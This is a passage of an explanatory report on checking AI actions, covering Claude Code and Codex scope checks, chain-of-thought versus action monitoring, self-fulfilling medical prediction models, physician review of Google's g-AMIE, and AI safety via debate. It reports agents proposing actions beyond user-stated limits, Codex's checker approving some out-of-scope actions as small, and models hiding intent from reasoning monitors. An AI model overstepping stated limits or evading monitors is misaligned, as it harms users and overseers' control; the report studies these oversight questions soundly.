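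When all three products ran the 128 tasks again with the added sentence stating the limits, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25 to 94 per cent. Correctness and authorisation overlap almost completely in these tasks, because the right result was to change every permitted item and nothing else.

The researchers wrote their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and accurate. A real user would have to think of the limits, and nobody has tested what happens when the user forgets one. But listing limits is less work than writing a full specification for a patch, since a single limit such as "only my own files" rules out many mistakes.

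Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. Its checker separately rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do, which seems like the right design. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated as high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium-risk. Its explanations for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

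So Codex made two separate judgements and then let one outweigh the other. This can be reasonable when the user has expressed no view, because few developers want to authorise every minor edit. But these actions broke a limit the user had stated. A user who says "only my own files" has ruled out deleting a colleague's file, even a small one with a backup.

### Monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning

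Auto mode does not use a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out while they work, though other monitors rely on it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor can read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that such monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

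Monitoring a model's actions and monitoring its reasoning catch different problems. If a model conceals a bad intention, its reasoning may look innocent, but an action monitor can still block a harmful command. If the commands each look harmless but their purpose is harmful, that purpose may show only in the reasoning. Anthropic therefore regards the two methods as complementary.

The agent's reasoning is probably the weaker guide to overeager behaviour. The agent is trying to help, so its reasoning contains no hostile plan and looks like ordinary problem-solving that goes one step too far. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

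Monitors may also become less able to rely on written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training helps models reason without writing anything down, and that later training can make them better at controlling what they do write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

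A company that wants both kinds of evidence could give everything to one monitor or run two separate monitors. Anthropic's comparison of inputs supports using two, since its classifier did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. Blocking an action whenever either monitor flags it would prevent a persuasive explanation from overriding the check on the command. It would also block more actions wrongly, because a false positive from either monitor would be enough to block an action.

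Monitors also differ in when they act. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for watching agents inside the company. Probes of a model's internal activity and a reviewing model come first, followed by an investigating agent and then people, who can step in before an incident grows. Such an investigation can cover a long series of actions, which helps when harm builds gradually, but it would come too late to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

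## Medical predictions that are accurate and harmful to follow

A doctor who acts on a medical prediction can affect whether it comes true. By contrast, deleting a customer record does not change whether it was a duplicate, and merging a patch does not change whether it passed its tests.

An *outcome prediction model* uses facts such as age and test results to estimate a patient's chance of an outcome, such as having a heart attack or surviving six months. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients. According to a reporting guideline quoted in *Prediction under interventions* (van Geloven, 2024), the models' primary use is to support clinical decisions.

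A hospital can turn a prediction into a treatment rule by choosing a threshold. If $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of the outcome for a patient with characteristics $x$, and $\lambda$ is the threshold, the rule is to treat the patient when

$$f(x) > \lambda.$$

If the predicted outcome is a heart attack, doctors using this rule treat the patients at highest risk, as they often do when prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs. If the outcome is survival, they treat the patients most likely to survive. Hospitals may want that when a treatment is scarce, like ventilators in a pandemic, or hard on the patient.

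Before adopting a model, hospitals usually look at its *discrimination*, meaning how well it separates patients who go on to have the outcome from those who don't. The most common measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Only the order of the predictions matters, so halving every prediction would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged.

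### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can keep a good AUC while its use makes patients worse off. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to give radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth it for them.

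Researchers then build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, according to a 1966 study the researchers cite, so the centre now gives it only to patients it doesn't help.

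To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. The model predicts 40 per cent survival for the first group and 70 per cent for the second, which exactly matches the centre's records. The threshold is 50 per cent.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
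| Survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Average survival | 55% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

When a model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC has a simple formula, which van Amsterdam and colleagues derive in an appendix. Here it is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 60 of the 90 who died had fast-growing ones. Under the new policy, the figures are 70 of 90 and 80 of 110:

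$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{70}{110}+\tfrac{60}{90}\right)\approx 0.65, \qquad \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{70}{90}+\tfrac{80}{110}\right)\approx 0.75.$$

Twenty more people die within six months, all in the group the model had ranked lower. Their deaths raise the model's AUC, so a reviewer who checked only that number would conclude that the model was working well.

### When a model is both self-fulfilling and harmful

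Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once a hospital starts using it. They call it *harmful* if some group of patients has worse expected outcomes than under the old policy. To prove when each happens, they assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. They also assume that the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital now treats only one of them, so treatment changes for only one group.

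If treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the model is self-fulfilling. It is harmful if the hospital withdraws treatment from a group that benefited, or starts treating a group that the treatment hurts. So when a treatment helps everyone and the hospital restricts it to the patients with the best outlook, the model is both self-fulfilling and harmful. The proof does not depend on how accurate the model was on past records, so choosing a more accurate model does not prevent the harm.

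A rising AUC can also be good news. With the same assumptions, and leaving out cases where nothing changes, the meaning of a rise or fall depends on whom the hospital treats now and whom it treated before:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
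| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart, which can happen because the group with the worse outlook does even worse or because the other group does even better. Suppose a second centre that has never used radiotherapy starts giving it only to the patients the same model identifies as high-risk, those with fast-growing tumours. Average survival rises from 45 to 55 per cent, but the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.65. A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUC had dropped would end a policy that was saving lives.

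This is a proof about a simplified hospital, supported by simulations. The simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore occur without unusual circumstances, but the simulations don't measure how often it occurs in practice. Real models use many features, and real doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. In April 2025, the biomedical informatics professor Ian Simpson said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that the NHS was not yet using such models very widely.

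### Calibration and retraining

Calibration looks like a better safeguard because it compares predictions with outcomes. In the invented example, the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent of them survived, so the model is no longer calibrated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi_f(x)$ be 1 if the old and new policies treat group $x$, and 0 if they don't. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the group's chance of survival with and without treatment. Then the new policy changes the group's survival by

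$$\big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\big(p_1(x)-p_0(x)\big).$$

A model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if this is zero for every group. That means that, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

"Not useful" is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the centre had instead stopped treating slow-growing tumours, average survival would have stayed at 55 per cent and the model would have remained calibrated. Half the patients would also have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them, as the experts had wanted.

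A loss of calibration can be an important warning if someone investigates the cause. If a model predicts 40 per cent survival for a group and only 20 per cent survive, the difference suggests that the new policy has done harm. But the usual response to a badly calibrated model is to retrain it on recent data. The retrained model would predict 20 per cent, so the mismatch would disappear, but the patients would still go untreated.

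*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO from such patients and they die. After retraining on these outcomes, the model predicts 0 per cent. ECMO could meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would have no records to show it.

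The paper also describes the reverse problem. A model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, and doctors prevent the collapse with fluids and drugs. The records then show what looks like a false alarm, so the model appears to perform worse when doctors respond well to its warnings. Van Amsterdam is one of the paper's authors, so the paper extends his argument to intensive care but isn't independent support for that argument.

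*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a partial fix, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and it can be hard to tell which outcomes were influenced. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who dies after doctors withhold ECMO might have died on the machine too, and the records don't show whether they would have.

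### The pneumonia model

Researchers in a large 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die found a related problem. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

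The rule that asthma predicts a lower risk of death from pneumonia described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that lowered it.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, but nobody could inspect the networks for similar patterns. In the logistic regression, anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

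Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, which the original project had missed. An expert can delete or redraw the term behind such a pattern, though this will usually make the model fit the old records less well. The repair also depends on someone noticing that the pattern makes no medical sense, which is easy with asthma but might not be with an unfamiliar combination of blood tests.

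Unlike the radiotherapy model, the pneumonia model would not have been self-fulfilling. If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and its accuracy would have dropped. Monitoring could have detected the mistake, but only after patients had died.

### Predicting the result of each treatment

The radiotherapy centre needed to know how much treatment would change each patient's chance of survival. In the notation above, this *treatment effect* is

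$$p_1(x) - p_0(x).$$

The treatment effect is 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones. Ranking patients by treatment effect gives the opposite order from ranking them by predicted survival.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, argue that a model meant to guide treatment should predict the outcome under each option that the doctor is considering. They show why changing an input in an ordinary model doesn't achieve this. A model fitted to the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand gives a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a doctor changes the entry to "no medication", the risk falls to 8 per cent. The likely reason is that people on medication tend to have had high blood pressure for longer, and the model has no record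 of that. Stopping the pills would probably raise her risk.

Using only the records of treated patients doesn't solve the problem either. In a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, all the studies used only patients who had received it. The stated main aim of eleven of them was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO, but doctors making that decision also need to know what happens to similar patients without it.

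Treatment effects are much harder to estimate than ordinary risks, because no patient's record shows both what happened with treatment and what would have happened without it. Randomised trials avoid most of the bias, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Medical records cover more people, but researchers need data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave radiotherapy mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, the treatment would look better than it is.

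Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested whether it is better to choose people by estimated treatment effect or by risk. They used data from five randomised trials, including trials of acupuncture for headaches, a job training programme and small school classes. When they simulated accurate estimates by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, choosing by treatment effect worked substantially better. This held even when the estimates were biased or the policymaker cared more about the people who were worst off.

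But a model could not estimate individual effects accurately with the information available in most of the trials. People at higher risk also tended to benefit more in most of the trials, though this varied a lot. So where good data on effects are missing, treating the people at highest risk can be reasonable. This doesn't justify the radiotherapy policy, which withheld treatment from the people at highest risk.

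The estimates may not need to be very accurate. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that a good decision requires only the right ranking of the options. If a model put the benefit of radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours at 10 points when it is really 20, the centre would still make the right choice, as long as 10 points was enough to outweigh the side effects. A model that misjudges the size of an effect can therefore be safe to follow, unlike the centre's original model, which predicted survival accurately but was harmful to follow.

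### Testing the policy

The most direct way to test a policy of using a model is a *cluster randomised trial*, in which randomly chosen hospitals or doctors get access to the model and the rest carry on as before. Researchers then compare how the patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to deploy. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts the model is cheaper, but a new drug or staffing change during the same period could hide harm or make a harmless model look harmful.

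Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that monitoring guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focused mostly or entirely on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, predictive performance would have improved.

Trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that they can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. The number of patients needed depends heavily on the size of the harm. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 390 in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in survival from 55 to 45 per cent at the usual significance level. It would need about 9,700 in each arm to detect a fall from 55 to 53 per cent. Randomising whole hospitals usually takes even more patients, because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

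The result also depends on what doctors do with the model's advice. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate three steps: whether the recommendation reaches the doctor's decision, whether the doctor follows it, and whether the patient gets the treatment the doctor chose. They warn that knowing how often doctors follow the advice overall is not enough. Suppose doctors at the radiotherapy centre override the model for a quarter of all patients. Average survival is 50 per cent if they do so by treating half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, but stays at 45 per cent if they do so by not treating half of those with slow-growing tumours. A trial at a hospital with sceptical doctors may therefore reveal little about the model's effect at a hospital where doctors follow it closely.

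### Was the prediction simply wrong?

One could object that none of this separates truth from safety. The centre needed to know how long patients would live without radiotherapy, but the model predicted their survival with it. For fast-growing tumours, it gave 40 per cent when the right answer was 20. On this view, the model's answer was incorrect, and nobody had set up a proper check for correctness. The proposal from van Geloven and colleagues fits this view, since they want developers to name the treatment decision first and then make the model predict what is needed to make it.

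This is a good diagnosis of the radiotherapy model, and developers should follow the advice. But someone can spot the model's error only if they know the centre plans to withdraw treatment. While everyone was still receiving radiotherapy, the 40 per cent figure was true, and the centre could safely have used it to plan care or tell families what to expect. Choosing the right question therefore means looking at the intended action and its consequences, which is part of an action check.

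Even a correct answer to the right question leaves part of the decision open. A patient who learns that radiotherapy would raise the chance of surviving six months from 20 to 40 per cent may still decline it because of the side effects. If there is one ECMO machine and two patients, the hospital has to decide whether to give it to the one who would benefit more or the one who is worse off. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can be strong moral reasons to prioritise people at higher risk, even when others would benefit more.

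The objection resembles the earlier argument that a fuller specification would make a separate check on patches unnecessary. If a patch's specification omits a requirement, anyone can write the missing test later and run it, because the code is still there. The radiotherapy centre can't correct an omission this way, because once it stops treating fast-growing tumours, it stops collecting the records that could show the treatment works.

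## A diagnostic system whose advice a physician must release

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients, works out what may be wrong with them and can propose treatment. Diagnosing and treating individual patients are regulated activities, so a licensed professional has to approve AMIE's conclusions before a patient hears them. In July 2025, Google presented guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version built around that requirement. It interviews the patient and drafts the advice, and a physician decides whether to release it.

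### Three agents and a physician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a system of three AI agents. One interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what the patient has told it and invites corrections.

Another agent reads each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any reply that contains individual medical advice. Individual medical advice means any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, including recommended tests, drugs or diet changes. After the interview, a third agent drafts a message to the patient and a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan.

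The physician sees the note, the message and the full transcript on one screen and can edit everything except the transcript. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The interviewing agent checks correctness by asking questions about rival diagnoses, though the system is checking its own work. The agent that rewrites replies checks only authorisation. It removes good advice along with bad, because nobody entitled to give the advice has approved it yet. The physician decides whether the diagnosis is right, whether the plan suits the patient and whether to authorise the message, and records all three decisions as a single choice.

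It isn't always clear what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations, their agreement was 80 per cent. In one test, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a request for information or a recommendation.

### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice during the interview. They wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews. Finally, independent physicians rated the results.

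| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Raters judged that none of g-AMIE's conversations definitely contained advice, compared with 15 per cent of the early-career physicians' conversations. But the physicians had no training in this way of working, and medical schools teach them to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go. Stutz and Harris (2025) warn in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the results do not mean g-AMIE is better than clinicians.

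The researchers also assessed *management*, which covers tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. Each scenario had a reference list of appropriate steps. On average, g-AMIE's plans included 38.5 per cent of those steps, compared with 32.9 and 34.1 per cent for the control groups' plans.

The scores of 81.7 per cent for diagnosis and 38.5 per cent for management measure different things, so they do not show that g-AMIE is twice as good at diagnosis as at management. The diagnosis score is the share of cases it got right, while the management score is the average share of listed steps that its plans included. A plan with four of ten listed steps scores 40 per cent, whether the other six are vital or optional. The physicians' ratings, which were generally lower for plans than for diagnoses, are better evidence that management was harder. Both automatic scores also came from Gemini 2.0 Flash,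 the model on which g-AMIE runs, so the grader may miss some of g-AMIE's errors.

### What the reviewing physicians changed

The reviewing physicians sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Programmers approved Claude Code's prompts at a similar rate, but approval fatigue probably doesn't explain the physicians' rate, because they had only about nine cases each and edited heavily. Across all three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 per cent of the sections, most often the plan.

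The independent raters judged the reviewers' decision about the message appropriate in 50.0 per cent of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 40.0 and 28.3 per cent for the control groups. The reviewers sent 56 of g-AMIE's messages, but the raters judged only 30 decisions appropriate, so at least 26 messages went out that a rater thought should have been changed or withheld. Some of the objections must have been fairly minor, because the raters scored overall quality as poor or worse in only 20 per cent of g-AMIE's cases.

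Editing did not reliably improve the diagnosis either. For g-AMIE, the rated quality of the diagnosis rose after edits in 4 cases, fell in 13 (21.7 per cent) and stayed the same in 43. Chance could just about explain the 13 to 4 split, and a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better. Still, there is no sign that the review made g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate. Edits tended to help the control groups, whose diagnoses started out worse.

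The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's plans generally made the choice of tests worse and the follow-up recommendations better. The physicians also often added advice to seek more urgent care, which g-AMIE and the control groups had all tended to leave out when it was needed.

One likely reason for the modest benefit is that the reviewers knew nothing about the patient that g-AMIE didn't. They could not examine the patient or order a blood test before deciding. Vedadi and colleagues found that the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong, but reviewing the same transcript gave them no new evidence about what was wrong with the patient.

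In interviews, reviewers also described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They had no training in the task. Even so, reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less time than a full consultation by text had taken physicians in an earlier study.

Sixty cases are too few to show whether review prevents rare disasters. If g-AMIE made a lethal mistake in one case in 200, a study of this size would have a 74 per cent chance of including none. Catching one such mistake could make review worthwhile even if many of the reviewers' other edits were unhelpful.

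### Waiting for the message

In one scenario, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain. Near the end of the interview, she mentioned that she had vomited twice in the past week and seen what looked like coffee grounds, which can be partly digested blood from a bleeding ulcer. g-AMIE replied that it could be "a sign of something significant", added it to her information and asked whether she had any other questions. When she asked if it could be cancer, g-AMIE told her that a doctor would review her case and that she would get instructions by email.

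The system correctly diagnosed Amy's peptic ulcer, and its draft message recommended an urgent examination of her stomach with a camera. The reviewing physician added that Amy should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned before then. That was probably the most important sentence in the message, and Amy could not see it until the physician had finished the review.

The draft plan also left out the ibuprofen she took for headaches, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. It listed spicy food, large meals and alcohol as things to avoid, and the physician did not add ibuprofen to the list. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have found nothing wrong.

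The warning about going to hospital did not depend on a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of treating a bleed in time is 50 times the harm of an unnecessary trip. Under the rule for acting, the trip is then justified whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. So g-AMIE could have been right to give the warning even if it was very unsure about the ulcer.

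Physicians could authorise such warnings in advance, with fixed wording for a fixed list of symptoms. This would still be real authorisation, since a physician would have approved a specific message for specific circumstances. The criteria would need to be chosen carefully, because loose ones would send many people to hospital unnecessarily. The reviewers also wanted options beyond sending a message or requesting a follow-up, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance.

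The study could not measure how much harm the delay does, because an actor does not get sicker while waiting for an email.

### Real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This time, AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible, as something to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if, for example, it could lead to clinical harm.

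The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke to three patients during or at the end of their chats, once to rule out an emergency and once to clarify when to seek emergency care. These patients got that kind of advice immediately, while Amy had to wait for it. However, live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation.

The patients were also fairly low-risk. Clinic staff had already decided that they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. AMIE's ability to recognise a real emergency has therefore not been tested in a clinic.

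Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's top seven suggestions in 88 cases (90 per cent) and was its first suggestion in 55 (56 per cent). Such a list is useful for preparing a consultation, but a doctor who treated every patient for the first item would treat the wrong condition nearly half the time.

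The 90 per cent figure may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctor who made it could have read AMIE's list beforehand. As with the harmful prognostic models, AMIE may have influenced the records used to judge it. It tended to score higher in these cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed, but its accuracy was high in both groups.

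AMIE's confidence was unrelated to the accuracy of its list of diagnoses. It rose during a conversation whether or not the final list was right, so a physician deciding whether to rely on AMIE's diagnosis could not use that confidence as $q$.

AMIE also wrote management plans, which the researchers kept from both patients and doctors. Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's compared them with what the doctors had done. They found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

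Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical records. They also had AMIE's transcript. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE, with less information, was right to keep more diagnoses open, which led to more expensive and less practical tests. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, add that the doctors knew the clinic and had a better idea of what it could do for a patient.

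### Treatment over several visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, is a larger test of management. It compares AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases, each spanning several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than the physicians' by more than a set margin. They also rated its treatments and tests as more precise and its plans closer to clinical guidelines.

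The guidelines were British, while the physicians worked in India and Canada. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, one referee asked whether the physicians would have done better against their local guidelines. Another read some of the physicians' conversations and found one "highly questionable". A weak comparison group makes AMIE look better. According to a Nature Asia summary, the researchers think AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care.

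The result fits with the Boston study, though it might not seem to. Comparing a plan with a guideline is a correctness check, with the guideline as the specification. A plan can pass this check and still be a poor choice for a patient who can't take time off work for three hospital visits, or for a clinic with a two-month wait for scans. The Boston doctors' advantage was in practicality and cost, which depend on facts like these.

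### What a signature adds

A physician's approval clearly adds accountability, which is valuable even when the physician releases the advice unchanged. If the advice harms someone, the patient or a regulator can question a licensed person who accepted responsibility for it.

The evidence that approval also makes patients safer is weaker. In the simulated study, approval led to some useful warnings, no clear improvement in diagnosis and many decisions that other physicians disagreed with. The Boston study suggests a physician can contribute more after examining the patient and reading the records, but it did not test approval because its doctors wrote their own plans instead of reviewing AMIE's.

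Responsibility may itself make physicians more careful. Vedadi and colleagues told their reviewers to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome, but real liability would probably have a stronger effect. It could also lead physicians to make defensive edits, such as adding tests that protect the physician more than the patient.

None of this helps if the physician has no time to read. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the Boston doctors said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This probably did little harm, because they were about to see the patient anyway. If a message had been waiting for their approval, they would have had to hold it back or sign it unread.

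The review screen could at least ask the physician separately whether the transcript supports the diagnosis and whether this patient can safely follow the plan. It could also put any emergency warning at the top, so the physician can release it immediately and edit the rest later. The extra questions would add a little work to an already tiring task, but they would give the hospital a record of which judgement the physician had made. In Amy's case, the question about the plan might also have prompted someone to think about the ibuprofen.

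## Debate: what a judge's verdict permits

The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts could read the whole interview and recognise a bad plan, but future AI systems may produce work that no expert can assess by reading it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system criticise such work in front of a human judge.

In the basic game, two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one system's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

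Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to know about the passport delay or the expedited service beforehand.

The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make every statement fit the facts, while an honest opponent needs to find only one that doesn't. If so, two systems that play well enough should both end up telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test and list ways it could fail, such as judges who believe whatever they want to hear.

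They also proved how far debate could extend what a judge can check under ideal conditions. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a trillion numbers. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

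A judge who can only make quick checks could use debate to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes (a class called PSPACE). If only one system offered proofs, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a short proof (a class called NP). The theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

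Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image. Given random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time.

Debate is mainly a way to train AI systems. A system trained this way can answer new questions without debating them, so there may be no verdict on the answer someone acts on.

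### Debating a fact and debating a decision

Irving and colleagues meant debate to cover proposed actions as well as questions. A system that controls a robot, for example, would need one debate per action during training. A person judging such a debate has to predict the action's consequences and decide how much each one matters.

An invented hospital uses software to calculate doses of an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. The software sets the dose at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, which is too much for very heavy patients. For them, the hospital's guideline uses an adjusted weight, which is the ideal weight plus 40 per cent of the excess. A man who weighs 120 kg and has an ideal weight of 70 kg has an adjusted weight of 90 kg, so he should get 450 mg instead of 600 mg. An AI system writes a change to the software so that it applies this formula.

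The first debate is about whether the calculation is right. The critic claims that the new formula overdoses thin patients. It would treat someone who weighs 50 kg and has an ideal weight of 70 kg as weighing 62 kg, and give them 310 mg instead of 250 mg. The author replies that the program applies the formula only to patients above their ideal weight. The judge enters the thin patient's details, sees 250 mg, and rules for the author.

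The second debate is about whether the change should go live tonight. The critic says the night nurses know about the old error and already cut the dose for heavy patients by a quarter. If they do the same to the corrected dose, the 120 kg man will get about 340 mg, which may be too little to stop a serious infection. The author replies that if the old version stays, any nurse who forgets to adjust will give him 600 mg.

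Both statements can be true. The judge has to estimate how many nurses make the adjustment and compare the harm of an untreated infection with the harm of kidney damage. The two debates need different evidence:

| | Is this calculation right? | Should it go live tonight? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The dosing guideline | The risk to patients that the hospital accepts |
| Evidence about the software | The code, the units of each input, and doses for test patients | Whether staff can restore the old version quickly, and whether other systems also adjust the dose |
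| Evidence about the hospital | None, if the guideline is settled | What the nurses do now, who is on duty, and how many heavy patients are due a dose |
| Permission | None | Approval of this version, for tonight, from whoever is responsible for the software |
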